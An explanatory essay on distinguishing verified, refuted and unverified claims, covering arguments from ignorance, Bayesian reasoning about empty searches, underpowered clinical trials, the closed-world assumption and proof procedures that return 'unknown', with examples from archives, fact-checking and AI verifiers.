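# Unverified Is Not False: Three-Valued Verification and Systems That Can Say "I Do Not Know"

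## Claims, checks and the three possible results

Checking a claim means comparing it with evidence, which may establish that the claim is true, establish that it is false, or do neither. Archivists, fact-checkers and the engineers who write proof software all get the third result from some of their checks, and most of them have a separate word for it.

Suppose a reader asks an archive's question-answering system whether Anna Berg, an invented poet, won a regional poetry prize in 1987. The prize goes to one person each year. If the jury's minutes for 1987 name Berg as the winner, the system can answer yes, and if they name somebody else, it can answer no. But if the minutes are missing, nothing in the archive shows who won.

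If the system reports "false" whenever it has no record, it may be wrong about Berg, who may well have won. The more serious problem is that it would also report "false" for every other entrant, which implies that nobody won the prize, although somebody did. It would even report "false" for the claim that Berg failed to win, since no record shows that either, and so it would reject both a claim and its negation. Reporting "true" unless a record contradicts the claim has the same problem, because it implies that every entrant won and that Berg both won and lost.

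Either rule also discards useful information, because a reader who knows the box is missing can try the local newspaper. A reader who is told "false" will probably stop looking and strike the prize from Berg's obituary, and the next researcher may take the omission as evidence that she never won it. If the answer is "true", the prize may go into a biography that is later cited as a source. Logicians call both mistakes the argument from ignorance, which means treating a statement as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it.

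### Claims, evidence and statuses

A claim is a statement definite enough to be true or false. A small change in wording can change whether it is true. If the jury hands out each year's prize the following spring, "Berg won the 1987 prize" can be true while "Berg won the prize in 1987" is false. *Fact Check Ratings*, the guide to verdicts on the American fact-checking site Snopes, says that a rating evaluates only the specific wording printed beside it.

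Evidence is whatever makes a claim more or less probable: minutes, a photograph, a measurement, a calculation. A verification procedure is a fixed method that takes a claim, together with some evidence or a budget for searching, and returns a status for the claim. For the prize, the whole procedure might read: open the minutes for that year; if they name the person, return "verified"; if they name someone else, return "refuted"; otherwise return "unverified". So the statuses are:

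- verified: the procedure established the claim;
- refuted: the procedure established the claim's negation;
- unverified: the procedure established neither.

Refuting a claim therefore takes much more than a lack of support. Minutes that name another poet refute the claim about Berg only because the prize has a single winner. If juries sometimes split the prize, the same minutes leave her claim unverified. Evidence can, however, refute a claim without contradicting it word for word. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of 4,568 real-world claims with evidence from the web, gives the example of a claim that half of some group had been vaccinated by 1 February. The evidence puts the figure at 33% on 31 January. An annotator may reason that a jump to 50% in one day is unlikely and count that against the claim. The designer of a procedure has to choose how much inference of this sort to allow, and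 two reasonable designers can give the same claim different statuses.

Names for the statuses vary by field. Proof software returns "unknown", while a fact-checking dataset uses "not enough evidence". Snopes uses "Unproven" for claims it could not rate "true" or "false" after examining the available evidence. Some checkers use only "supported" and "not supported", which groups claims that the evidence contradicts with claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, audited encyclopedia articles that language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) had written from memory. They chose the labels "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" to keep those two kinds of claims separate.

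### Soundness and completeness

How far people can rely on a procedure depends on its soundness and completeness. A procedure is sound if every claim it declares verified is true and every claim it declares refuted is false. It is complete if it verifies or refutes every claim in its scope.

The clearest examples come from neural-network verification. A program tries to prove that a network behaves as required over a range of inputs, for instance that no tiny change to a given photograph alters the label the network gives it.

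A program that searches for a bad input and returns "true" whenever it finds none is not sound, because it will return "true" if a bad input exists but the search misses it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a program is still complete, because it will correctly return "true" whenever there are no bad inputs.

Interval arithmetic, a method that computes a lower and an upper limit for the network's output, is not complete. If the output must never fall below zero, limits of 2 and 5 prove that the network meets the requirement, and limits of −5 and −2 prove that it does not. Limits of −1 and 4 prove neither, so the method is inconclusive, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

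Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A procedure that returns "unverified" for every claim is sound but useless. The archive's rule that "no record means false" is complete only because it treats unverified claims as false.

Authors do not all define soundness the same way. Boetius and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine, which matches the definition above. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys programs that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and applies soundness only to "holds". It counts a wrong "violated" as a failure of completeness. A program that overestimates the range of a network's outputs can make this error when its estimate includes forbidden values that the real outputs never reach. So a verifier that is sound in the survey's sense may still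 refute a true claim. For Berg, a false "she did not win" is no better than a false "she won", so the stricter definition is safer for claims about people and events.

A guarantee of soundness also covers only the claim that the procedure examined. Verifiers generally treat a network as exact mathematics, but computers round numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 when evaluated from left to right, but as 1 if the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but are designed to misbehave when the hardware adds numbers in a particular order or at a particular precision. These networks misled every verifier they tested. A verifier's proof can therefore be valid for the exact mathematical network without guaranteeing how that network behaves when it runs on a computer.

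An archive cannot prove a claim the way mathematics can, because a secretary may have written down the wrong name. Outside mathematics, "verified" means that the evidence met a stated standard, and that standard is sounder the less often it accepts false claims.

### Truth, status and answer

Whether Berg won is a fact about 1987, and no later search can alter it. What a check established is a fact about the check: it depends on the procedure, the evidence within reach and the date. What the system tells the reader is a further matter, because a system can report its result, withhold it, or say something that no result supports. Withholding an answer is abstention. These come apart in every combination:

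| Did Berg win? | Status after the check | Answer to the reader | What the answer amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Verified | "She won" | A report of the result |
| Yes | Verified | "I do not know" | Abstention despite a definite result |
| Yes | Unverified | "She won" | A correct guess |
| Yes | Unverified | "She did not win" | A wrong guess |
| Yes | Unverified | "I have no record for 1987" | Abstention, with the reason |
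| No | Unverified | "She did not win" | A correct guess |

A reader who sees only the sentence "She won" cannot tell whether it reports what the minutes show or is a lucky guess. Guessing can be reasonable. A well-calibrated system, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, can offer a guess and label it as one. A plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact is usually called a hallucination.

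A claim's status can change even when its truth does not. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check*, a local news column, rules a statement "Unfounded" when evidence can neither confirm nor disprove it, and its editors ask what should happen when that evidence turns up later. The ruling should change, but that doesn't mean the original was mistaken, since it described the evidence available at the time.

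In January 2026, chatbots publicly confused unverified claims with false ones. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." That version's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not verify the claim from memory, but it presented the claim as false. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) infers that the error came more from inconsistent decisions about when to search than from stale data. That seems right, since the model is unlikely to have been retrained in two days. Perplexity, a rival service, moved from the evidence to the facts within a single reply. It first said that no credible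 reporting supported the premise, then that there had been no such invasion, and then suggested that the user had probably encountered misinformation.

The opposite error, a definite finding reported as "don't know", is harder to notice. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced one through an automated fact-checker that uses a language model as judge. The test claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday does honour those contributions. The judge concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic safeguard found no passage to back that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information".

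This was not an isolated case. The version of the system that ran one search per claim returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite correct label, and for 33 of them the judge had the complete evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33, and safeguards overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. The researchers had deliberately made the evidence easy to find, so we can learn little from these counts about how often search is at fault on the open web. But they do show that "not enough information" may result from how the checker works and have little to do with the evidence. The result may also be unstable, since the judge changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims in a second run on identical inputs.

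### Why a check ends without a verdict

The bare word "unverified" does not tell a reader why the check fell short. The reason matters, because it determines what to do next.

- Nobody looked. ChatGPT's first answer about Maduro belongs here, as does any social-media post that no fact-checker has opened. People tend to misread this silence. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how correction systems handle requests for verification, cites a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, adds to the problem. Contributors can judge a post "not misleading", but X never displays those notes, so a post that passed inspection looks the same as a post that nobody inspected.

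- The search was weak. A catalogue search for "Berg" will miss a winner whom the jury listed under her married name. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports the same weakness in software: on a set of scientific claims, retrieval failed mainly where the claim used synonyms that the relevant abstract did not contain. A better search may settle such a claim.

- The checker had the evidence and mishandled it, as with Labor Day. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* also found systems filing informal paraphrases of scientific findings under "not enough information", apparently because they did not recognise the finding in everyday words. More searching is wasted effort here.

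- The evidence conflicts. The newspaper names Berg and the printed programme names another poet. *AVeriTeC* gives such claims a label of their own, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", on the ground that sources may legitimately disagree, whereas Snopes folds self-contradictory evidence into "Unproven". Either way the claim is unverified, but a reader who learns of the conflict knows a good deal more than one who hears that nothing turned up.

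- Time ran out. Some neural-network verifiers keep splitting a hard problem into easier pieces and would reach a verdict eventually, though "eventually" can exceed anyone's patience. A crash is a different matter. Pavlíček and colleagues count malformed replies and unfinished runs as operational failures and never as abstentions; 262 of the 4,688 tasks in their main comparison ended like that. The claim is no better established after a crash than after an inconclusive check, but a breakdown reveals nothing about the evidence, and the remedy is to run the check again.

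- The question has no determinate answer, or has none yet. In March 2023 Snopes filed under "Unproven" the question whether Donald Trump would be handcuffed at his arraignment, and only waiting could settle that. Waiting does not help if the 1987 jury announced Berg's name, withdrew it after a quarrel and never named a replacement. Whether she "won" then depends on what the word means, and the reader has to reword the claim before any archive can help, perhaps to "the jury announced Berg as the winner".

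## When finding nothing counts against a claim

A check that leaves a claim unverified can still make the claim less likely. Suppose the jury's shortlist for 1987 has survived and names Anna Berg and another invented poet, Karin Lund. A researcher with nothing else to go on gives Berg an even chance of having won. She then searches the local newspaper for a report of Berg's win and finds none. The more likely she was to find a report if Berg had won, the more this should lower her estimate.

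### Why an empty search must lower the probability

Write H for the claim and E for the event that the search turns up evidence for it. P(H) is the probability of the claim before the search, usually called the prior. P(H|E) is its probability given that the search succeeded. The sign ¬ means "not", so P(H|¬E) is the probability of the claim after a search that found nothing. Bayes' theorem relates these quantities:

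P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that finding evidence would raise the claim's probability, so that P(H|E) is greater than P(H). By the theorem, this requires P(E|H) to be greater than P(E), which means that the search is more likely to succeed if the claim is true than it is overall. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality, so P(¬E|H) is less than P(¬E). Now apply the theorem to the empty search:

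P(H|¬E) = P(¬E|H) × P(H) / P(¬E)

Since P(¬E|H) is smaller than P(¬E), the right-hand side is smaller than P(H), so the empty search lowers the probability of the claim. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) calls this the "risk principle", under which a test that could support a hypothesis could also count against it.

The reasoner has to take into account everything she knows. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Tracks are evidence that a bear has visited, so clean snow is normally evidence that none has. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up the tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear has visited, so it isn't evidence for either. The theorem doesn't apply because a bear's visit no longer makes visible tracks more likely.

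### How much an empty search counts

Dividing Bayes' theorem for H by the same theorem for ¬H gives the size of the change:

P(H|¬E) / P(¬H|¬E) = (1 − d)/(1 − f) × P(H) / P(¬H)

Here d, the detection probability, is the chance that the search would find evidence if the claim were true. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it would find apparent evidence if the claim were false, perhaps because the newspaper misprinted the winner's name. The fraction (1 − d)/(1 − f) is the likelihood ratio of an empty search. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence against the claim, and a ratio of 1 doesn't change the claim's probability.

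With a prior of 0.5, the odds on Berg start at 1 to 1. If d is 0.9 and f is 0.01, an empty search multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.10, which leaves a probability of about 0.09. The table gives the probability for other values of d, with the same prior and f.

| Detection probability d | Likelihood ratio of an empty search | Probability after an empty search | Probability after a find |
|---|---|---|---|
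| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| No search | 1 | 0.5 | – |

A weak search can raise the probability of a claim much more than it can lower it. At d = 0.05, finding something would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.83, while finding nothing lowers it only to 0.49. The search finds nothing 97% of the time, so the average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 0.5.

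If nobody searches, nobody will find anything, whether Berg won or lost. As Stephens points out, the condition behind the theorem then fails, and the probability stays at 0.5. The same is true if a search breaks down. Strevens distinguishes a completed fossil dig that found nothing from an expedition that has not reported back and from one whose truck broke down on the way. Only the completed dig is evidence about the fossils. The missing minutes are more like the broken truck. Unless somebody removed them because of what they contained, they are as likely to be missing if Berg won as if Lund did.

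For the newspaper, d is the product of three chances. The paper must have printed the result, the issue must have survived, and the search must find the report. If the chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, then d is about 0.49. Each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the search would still miss a real win about half the time.

People can often measure d instead of guessing it. If the minutes for thirty other years survive, the researcher can search the newspaper for those thirty winners the same way she searched for Berg. If she finds 27, and 1987 was an ordinary year for the newspaper, d is about 0.9. Searching for known losers in the same way gives an estimate of f. Fact-checkers rarely have such a test set for a new claim, and instead use house rules to decide what an empty search means.

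Many weak searches that find nothing can together be strong evidence against a claim. If each has a detection probability of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, 56 empty searches count as much as one empty search with a detection probability of 0.9. This holds only if the searches would fail for unrelated reasons. If the newspaper misspelled Berg's name, searching the same catalogue for the correct spelling 56 times is no better than searching it once.

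An empty search can also be strong evidence against a claim and still leave it more likely than not. Suppose the researcher has a letter in which a juror congratulates Berg, so she starts with a probability of 0.95 that Berg won. An empty search with a detection probability of 0.9 lowers that to 0.66, so she should still think Berg probably won.

### What the slogan gets right

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule about searches that could have succeeded. It is still a valid warning about weak searches, which seems to be how it began. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the exact wording to an 1895 dispute over boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked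 where the moraine was, the bank of debris a glacier leaves at its front. Thomas Sheppard replied that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that even a missing moraine would not rule out an ice sheet. He credited the slogan to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell.

Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. According to a rival theory, the land had been under the sea and drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell objected that a sea at that height would have left traces in innumerable places, and hardly any had turned up. This need not contradict his slogan, because a single moraine can easily disappear, whereas a sea that covers a country leaves so many traces that some should survive.

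In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to analyse the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A fossil intermediate in form between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor. Probability theory then implies that failing to find one is evidence that they do not. But this evidence is usually very weak, because few animals fossilise and people dig up few of the fossils. Sober takes the slogan to be a mild exaggeration, in which people say that something makes no difference when it makes very little.

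Strevens finds this reading odd, since statisticians print the slogan on T-shirts and it would be strange to advertise a falsehood. He suggests that they mean something else: absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective evidence he means evidence whose weight investigators can agree on. Consider the claim that a particular intermediate animal once existed. If it never existed, nobody can find its fossil, so f is 0. A find then settles the matter for everyone, whatever they think d was. The weight of an empty dig depends entirely on d, and d depends on how the animal lived, what hunted it, whether its remains lay where they could fossilise and whether the expedition dug there. A scientist who puts d at 0.9 goes from 0.5 to 0.09 after an empty dig, and a colleague who puts it at 0.05 goes to 0.49. They agree that the empty dig counts against the animal, but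 one concludes that it probably never existed and the other that nobody has looked hard enough. (Some theorists would give d a range of values here instead of a single number.)

The probability of a find also depends on d, so one might object that a find is no more objective. The objection is fair when the claim is common ancestry, since an intermediate animal might have existed even if the species have separate origins. Strevens answers that the disputed part cancels out. Suppose there was one possible intermediate form, which certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a 20% chance of existing otherwise. Let s be the chance that such an animal fossilises and that the expedition finds the fossil. The likelihood ratio of a find is s/(0.2s), which equals 5 whatever s is. For an empty dig the ratio is (1 − s)/(1 − 0.2s), which is 0.96 if s is 0.05 and 0.12 if s is 0.9, so disagreement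 about s still affects the result.

The arithmetic is right, and it explains why fossil hunters value finds so much more than failures. But Strevens accepts that on this view no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence against something's existence, unless the searchers had covered every place it could be. He is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and he allows that it may go too far. It does seem to go too far wherever people can measure d, as with the thirty other prizewinners. The objection is much stronger for the distant past, where nobody has a list of animals known to have existed that they could use to test the search.

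The dispute among geologists over when plate tectonics began on Earth is a case of this kind. Certain rocks seem to form only where one plate slides beneath another, and apart from a few doubtful examples, all those found date from the last billion years or so. Brewer reports that the geologist Robert Stern takes their absence from older strata as evidence that plates were not moving then. Others reply that erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the older rocks, or that plate movement did not always produce them. Brewer thinks geologists can never strongly expect to find evidence from so long ago, but that they are still right to treat its absence as evidence, because doing so prompts them to investigate questions such as how rocks survive.

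That is a good reason to investigate the claim, but not clearly a reason to believe it. Stern tries to show that d is higher than it looks. He argues, for example, that other signs of plate movement survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, and evidence also survives from the last billion years, so evidence from the period in between should have survived too. This assumes that nothing unusually destructive happened in that period. If the assumption is wrong, so is the estimate of d. Palaeontologists made a similar mistake with the coelacanth, a fish they believed had been extinct since the Cretaceous because later rocks held no trace of it, until someone caught a live one off South Africa in 1938.

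### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

People can also get the direction of the evidence wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example from the months before the United States interned Japanese Americans. On 21 February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. A questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage so far. Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and had convinced him that sabotage was coming, timed like the attack on Pearl Harbor.

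Yudkowsky objects that although a fifth column, an organised group of enemy sympathisers, might well delay its sabotage, an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. The months without sabotage therefore lowered the probability that one existed. The theorem also implies that if the lack of sabotage had been evidence for a fifth column, actual sabotage would have been evidence against one, and it is hard to imagine Warren accepting that.

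Warren has a partial defence, because he was talking about a disciplined group waiting for its moment. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: a disciplined group that would wait, scattered saboteurs who would already have struck, and no saboteurs at all. A quiet period rules out the scattered saboteurs and raises the probability of a disciplined group from one third to one half. The theorem still holds, because the probability that there are saboteurs of any kind falls from two thirds to one half.

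But this defence helps Warren only a little. The quiet months are evidence for a disciplined group over scattered saboteurs, but not over there being no saboteurs. A group that was certain to wait would have made the quiet exactly as likely as no group would, and one that might have struck early would have made it less likely. Anyone who feared a disciplined group in February 1942 needed other evidence that it existed.

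### When an argument from ignorance is sound

Logicians list the argument from ignorance among the fallacies, but people reason in much the same way all the time without going wrong. Somebody who sees no elephant in the kitchen is right to conclude that there isn't one. Stephens borrows an account of the difference from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who puts the good version like this:

- I have no evidence that the claim is true.
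- If it were true, I would have evidence.
- Therefore it is false.

This argument is valid, and it is sound when both premises are true. It is a fallacy when the middle premise is false or when the arguer has never considered that premise. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's silence that the culprit was no stranger to it. His inference is good only if the dog barks at strangers.

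Stephens notes that in most real cases the middle premise is not strictly true. Dogs usually bark at strangers, and newspapers usually print prize results. The detection probability d then replaces the premise. The higher d is, the stronger the argument that the claim is false, but there is no such argument without a search.

A search that finds nothing can also count more strongly against some claims than against others. Suppose 300 people take a new drug in a trial and none has a seizure. If the drug caused seizures in one person in fifty, the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99%, so the trial is excellent evidence against a risk that large. If it caused them in one person in ten thousand, the chance would be about 3%, so the trial is almost no evidence against a risk that small. "There is no evidence that the drug causes seizures" is true in both cases, so the sentence is of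 little use by itself.

A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution has not proved its case, on the principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The verdict of "not guilty" is a decision about how to treat the defendant. It does not require anyone to believe that the defendant is innocent, so it is not an argument from ignorance, although it can look like one.

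### Trials too small to find anything

The problem of weak searches arises in clinical trials. A trial compares two treatments, and by convention a difference is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Doctors often call a trial without a significant difference "negative". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to the word because it implies that the treatments are equally good, when the trial may have been too small to tell them apart.

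Statisticians call a trial's probability of detecting a real effect its power. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 published trials that found no significant difference. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. A similar sample of trials from 1988 showed no improvement.

One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals veins, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The trial's designers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had only 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they thought worthwhile existed. If the trial used the conventional 5% threshold, it also had a 5% chance of a significant result if there was no difference. The likelihood ratio of a "not significant" result was then 0.95/0.95,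 or 1, so that result alone gave no evidence about whether the worthwhile difference or no difference was more likely.

In the full data, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) included differences of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates. The researchers still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

Such mistakes can delay a good treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect. A reader who counted the other nineteen as evidence against the drugs would have rejected them. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the treatment reduced deaths by 22%. Even five significant results should have suggested that the drugs worked, because if they did nothing, only about one trial in 24 would reach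 significance by chance.

Altman and Bland are also wary of public officials who say there is "no evidence" of a danger. They advise asking first whether anybody has any data. If so, the useful figure is an estimate of the size of the risk with its confidence interval. One of the open questions they listed in August 1995 was whether people could catch the disease BSE from cattle. The following March, the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new, fatal brain disease in humans.

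### How a trial can support "no important difference"

No trial can show that two treatments have exactly the same effect, since a large enough trial might always reveal a tiny difference. But a trial can show that any difference is too small to matter. This is the purpose of an equivalence test. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that doctors and patients would regard as unimportant. They then test two hypotheses: that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. If the data reject both, the true difference probably lies within the margin. In practice, researchers check whether the whole confidence interval does. (With the usual 5% tests, a 90% interval is enough, so the 95% intervals below are slightly stricter than necessary.)

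Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points in the cure rate.

| 95% confidence interval for the difference | Ordinary test | What the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| −12 to +20 | Not significant | Neither conclusion |
| −2 to +3 | Not significant | No important difference |
| +1 to +4 | Significant | A real difference, too small to matter |
| +7 to +15 | Significant | An important difference |

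An ordinary test gives the same result, "not significant", for the intervals in the top two rows, although one trial has ruled out every important difference and the other has ruled out hardly anything. The equivalence test separates them because it assumes an important difference unless the data show otherwise. A small, noisy trial cannot show this, so its result stays inconclusive. With an ordinary test, readers tend to take the same trial as proof of no effect.

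The choice of margin matters a great deal because almost any two treatments are "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, discuss a trial of adenoidectomy, the removal of tissue behind the nose, to prevent ear infections in children. The researchers concluded that the operation is not effective, but their confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%. They had been looking for a reduction of 25%. If that figure is also an absolute reduction, the trial ruled out the benefit they were looking for. It did not rule out a smaller benefit that many parents would want, so "not effective" was too strong. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the editorial that prompted Altman and Bland's letter, Alderson (2004) asks researchers to report uncertain results and make the uncertainty clear.

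### Treating what cannot be derived as false

Some computer systems treat every claim that they cannot prove as false, and this is correct for certain kinds of data. An airline's timetable lists only the flights that exist, since listing those that don't would take up far more room. If no row connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a traveller concludes that the airline has no such flight. The traveller is assuming that any positive fact that does not follow from the database is false, a rule that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter called the closed-world assumption in the 1970s. Without this assumption, in what is called an open-world reading, the missing row would leave the flight unverified.

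*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a version that a program can carry out. The program tries to prove P from the facts and rules in its database, and infers "not P" if every possible proof fails. But some searches never finish. Suppose a database has the rule that a route exists from one city to another if a route exists in the opposite direction. A simple program that looks for a route from Vancouver to Toulouse will look for one from Toulouse to Vancouver, then for the first route again, and so on forever. No proof exists, so under the closed-world assumption there is no route, but the program never returns "no" because its search never finishes.

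Clark justifies negation as failure, which resembles an argument from ignorance, by treating the database as containing an unstated premise. Suppose the database lists flights from Vancouver to Calgary and to Toronto, and nothing else. Read literally, it says that a city has a flight from Vancouver *if* it is Calgary or Toronto. Clark reads this as "if *and only if*", and adds that differently named cities are different cities. From this "completed database", ordinary logic proves that no flight goes from Vancouver to Toulouse. Clark showed that whenever a program infers "not P" by failure, "not P" follows from the completed database. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for databases in which each rule derives one positive fact from other positive facts. For such databases, the method is therefore sound and complete relative to the completed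 database. But if the airline forgot to enter a flight to Toulouse, the traveller gets a wrong answer from a valid proof.

These conclusions are also easy to overturn. In ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion, but here adding one row for Toulouse removes one. The closed-world assumption, like the archive's rule that "no record means false", can also produce contradictions. The shortlist implies that Berg or Lund won but not which of them, so the assumption makes both "Berg won" and "Lund won" false, which contradicts the shortlist.

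The closed-world assumption is the case of the search formula where d = 1. If the database is certain to contain every true fact of a given kind, and the program is certain to find each one, the likelihood ratio of an empty search is (1 − 1)/(1 − f) = 0, so the probability of the claim falls to zero from any prior below 1. Walton's middle premise, "if it were true, I would have evidence", amounts to the same condition.

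A medical record that doesn't mention an allergy seldom rules one out. Suppose that 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin, that 60% of their records mention the allergy, and that 1% of other patients' records mention one by mistake. A record with no mention then lowers the probability of an allergy from 10% to about 4%, so software that treats the blank as "not allergic" will be wrong about roughly one such patient in 23. An entry that reads "no known drug allergies" is much better evidence than a blank, because it suggests that somebody asked.

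Even a very good database can mislead people who treat it as perfect. Suppose a timetable lists 99.9% of real flights, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a traveller's ticket makes her 99.9% sure that her flight exists. If she looks it up and finds nothing, the formula gives a chance of about 50% that the flight exists. She should call the airline, but software that assumes d = 1 would report that there is no such flight.

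The designer can avoid much of this by applying the closed-world assumption only where the records are complete. If the jury's minutes survive in full for every year up to 1986 and always name the winner, the archive's system can safely treat a missing name as a refutation for those years. For 1987 it should return "unverified".

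## Procedures that prove, refute or return "unknown"

The archive's system returns "unverified" for 1987 because it can establish neither that Berg won nor that she lost. Programs that check mathematics and software similarly search for a proof of a claim and for a counterexample to it. If they find neither before they run out of time or memory, they return "unknown", which means the same as "unverified".

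A procedure that tests whether a given whole number is the sum of three cubes of whole numbers, with negative numbers allowed, can prove the claim, refute it or return "unknown".

- For 43 the claim is true, because 3³ + 2³ + 2³ = 27 + 8 + 8 = 43.
- For 41 it is false. Dividing a cube by 9 always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8, and no three cubes with such remainders can add up to a number that leaves 5, as 41 does.
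- For 42 the remainder is 6, so the argument from remainders doesn't apply. By 2016 mathematicians had searched every number up to 10^15 without finding a solution. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three 17-digit numbers that work.

In 2016, a program that checked the claim about 42 should have returned "unknown". If it had returned "refuted" because the search had been so long, it would have been wrong.

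### The basic design

A procedure of this kind has five steps:

1. Fix the exact claim and a budget of time and memory.
2. Search for something that would establish the claim, such as three suitable numbers, and pass each candidate to a checker. Here the checker cubes the numbers and adds them up.
3. Search for something that would refute the claim, such as an argument from remainders, and pass each candidate to a second checker, which goes through the argument step by step.
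4. If the first checker accepts a candidate, return "verified". If the second one does, return "refuted".
5. If the budget runs out first, return "unknown".

A candidate that passes its checker is a certificate, which other people can check without repeating the search. For example, finding three integers whose cubes sum to 42 took more than a million hours of computing time, but a laptop can check them in under a second.

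The procedure is sound as long as both checkers are sound, even if the searches are unreliable. For example, a language model could guess triples of numbers, and the checker would reject the wrong ones. Better searches only reduce the number of claims that end as "unknown".

A counterexample needs as much checking as a proof. In *Colombo* (2026), a system in which language models work on research problems, a proposed counterexample must satisfy the claim's assumptions and contradict its conclusion. For instance, 11 is not the sum of two primes, but it does not refute the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because 11 is odd.

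If both checkers accept, at least one of them is faulty, because a claim can't be both true and false. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an emergency that interrupts the work, and its system never picks one of the two verdicts.

### Why a failed search is not a verdict

A procedure that refutes every claim it can't prove, instead of searching for counterexamples, follows the archive's rule that "no record means false". Wong and colleagues prove that such a procedure is unsound whenever there is a true claim it can't prove, because it returns "refuted" for that claim when the correct result is "unknown".

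People who test software often take the opposite shortcut and treat a program as correct because it passed its tests. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, found a case in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks for AI agents. The task was to write a fast program for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, which is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one matrix of each size from 2×2 to 10×10, and an agent's program passed them all and received full marks. A verifier that searched longer, through 4,083 arrays, found a 2×2 matrix for which a rounding error made the program's answer wrong.

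A failed search settles a claim if it covered every possible case. Trying all triples of integers from −100 to 100 and finding nothing proves that no solution exists *in that range*. Full coverage is the condition d = 1 in the formula for empty searches. No search can meet this condition for the sum of three cubes, because there are infinitely many triples.

Software can also mistakenly record a breakdown as a refutation. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) examined a system that used three language models to judge attempted proofs of an open problem. The system accepted a proof only if all three models approved it, and it counted an unreadable reply or a failed connection as a rejection. In 10 of 12 verification events, at least one model failed in this way, so the system could not have accepted even a correct proof, and it displayed no error. It should have returned "unknown" for those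 ten and tried again.

Requiring unanimity was still sensible. When the models did work, one approved three supposed solutions that another rejected, so a system that used only the first as its judge would have announced a solution three times.

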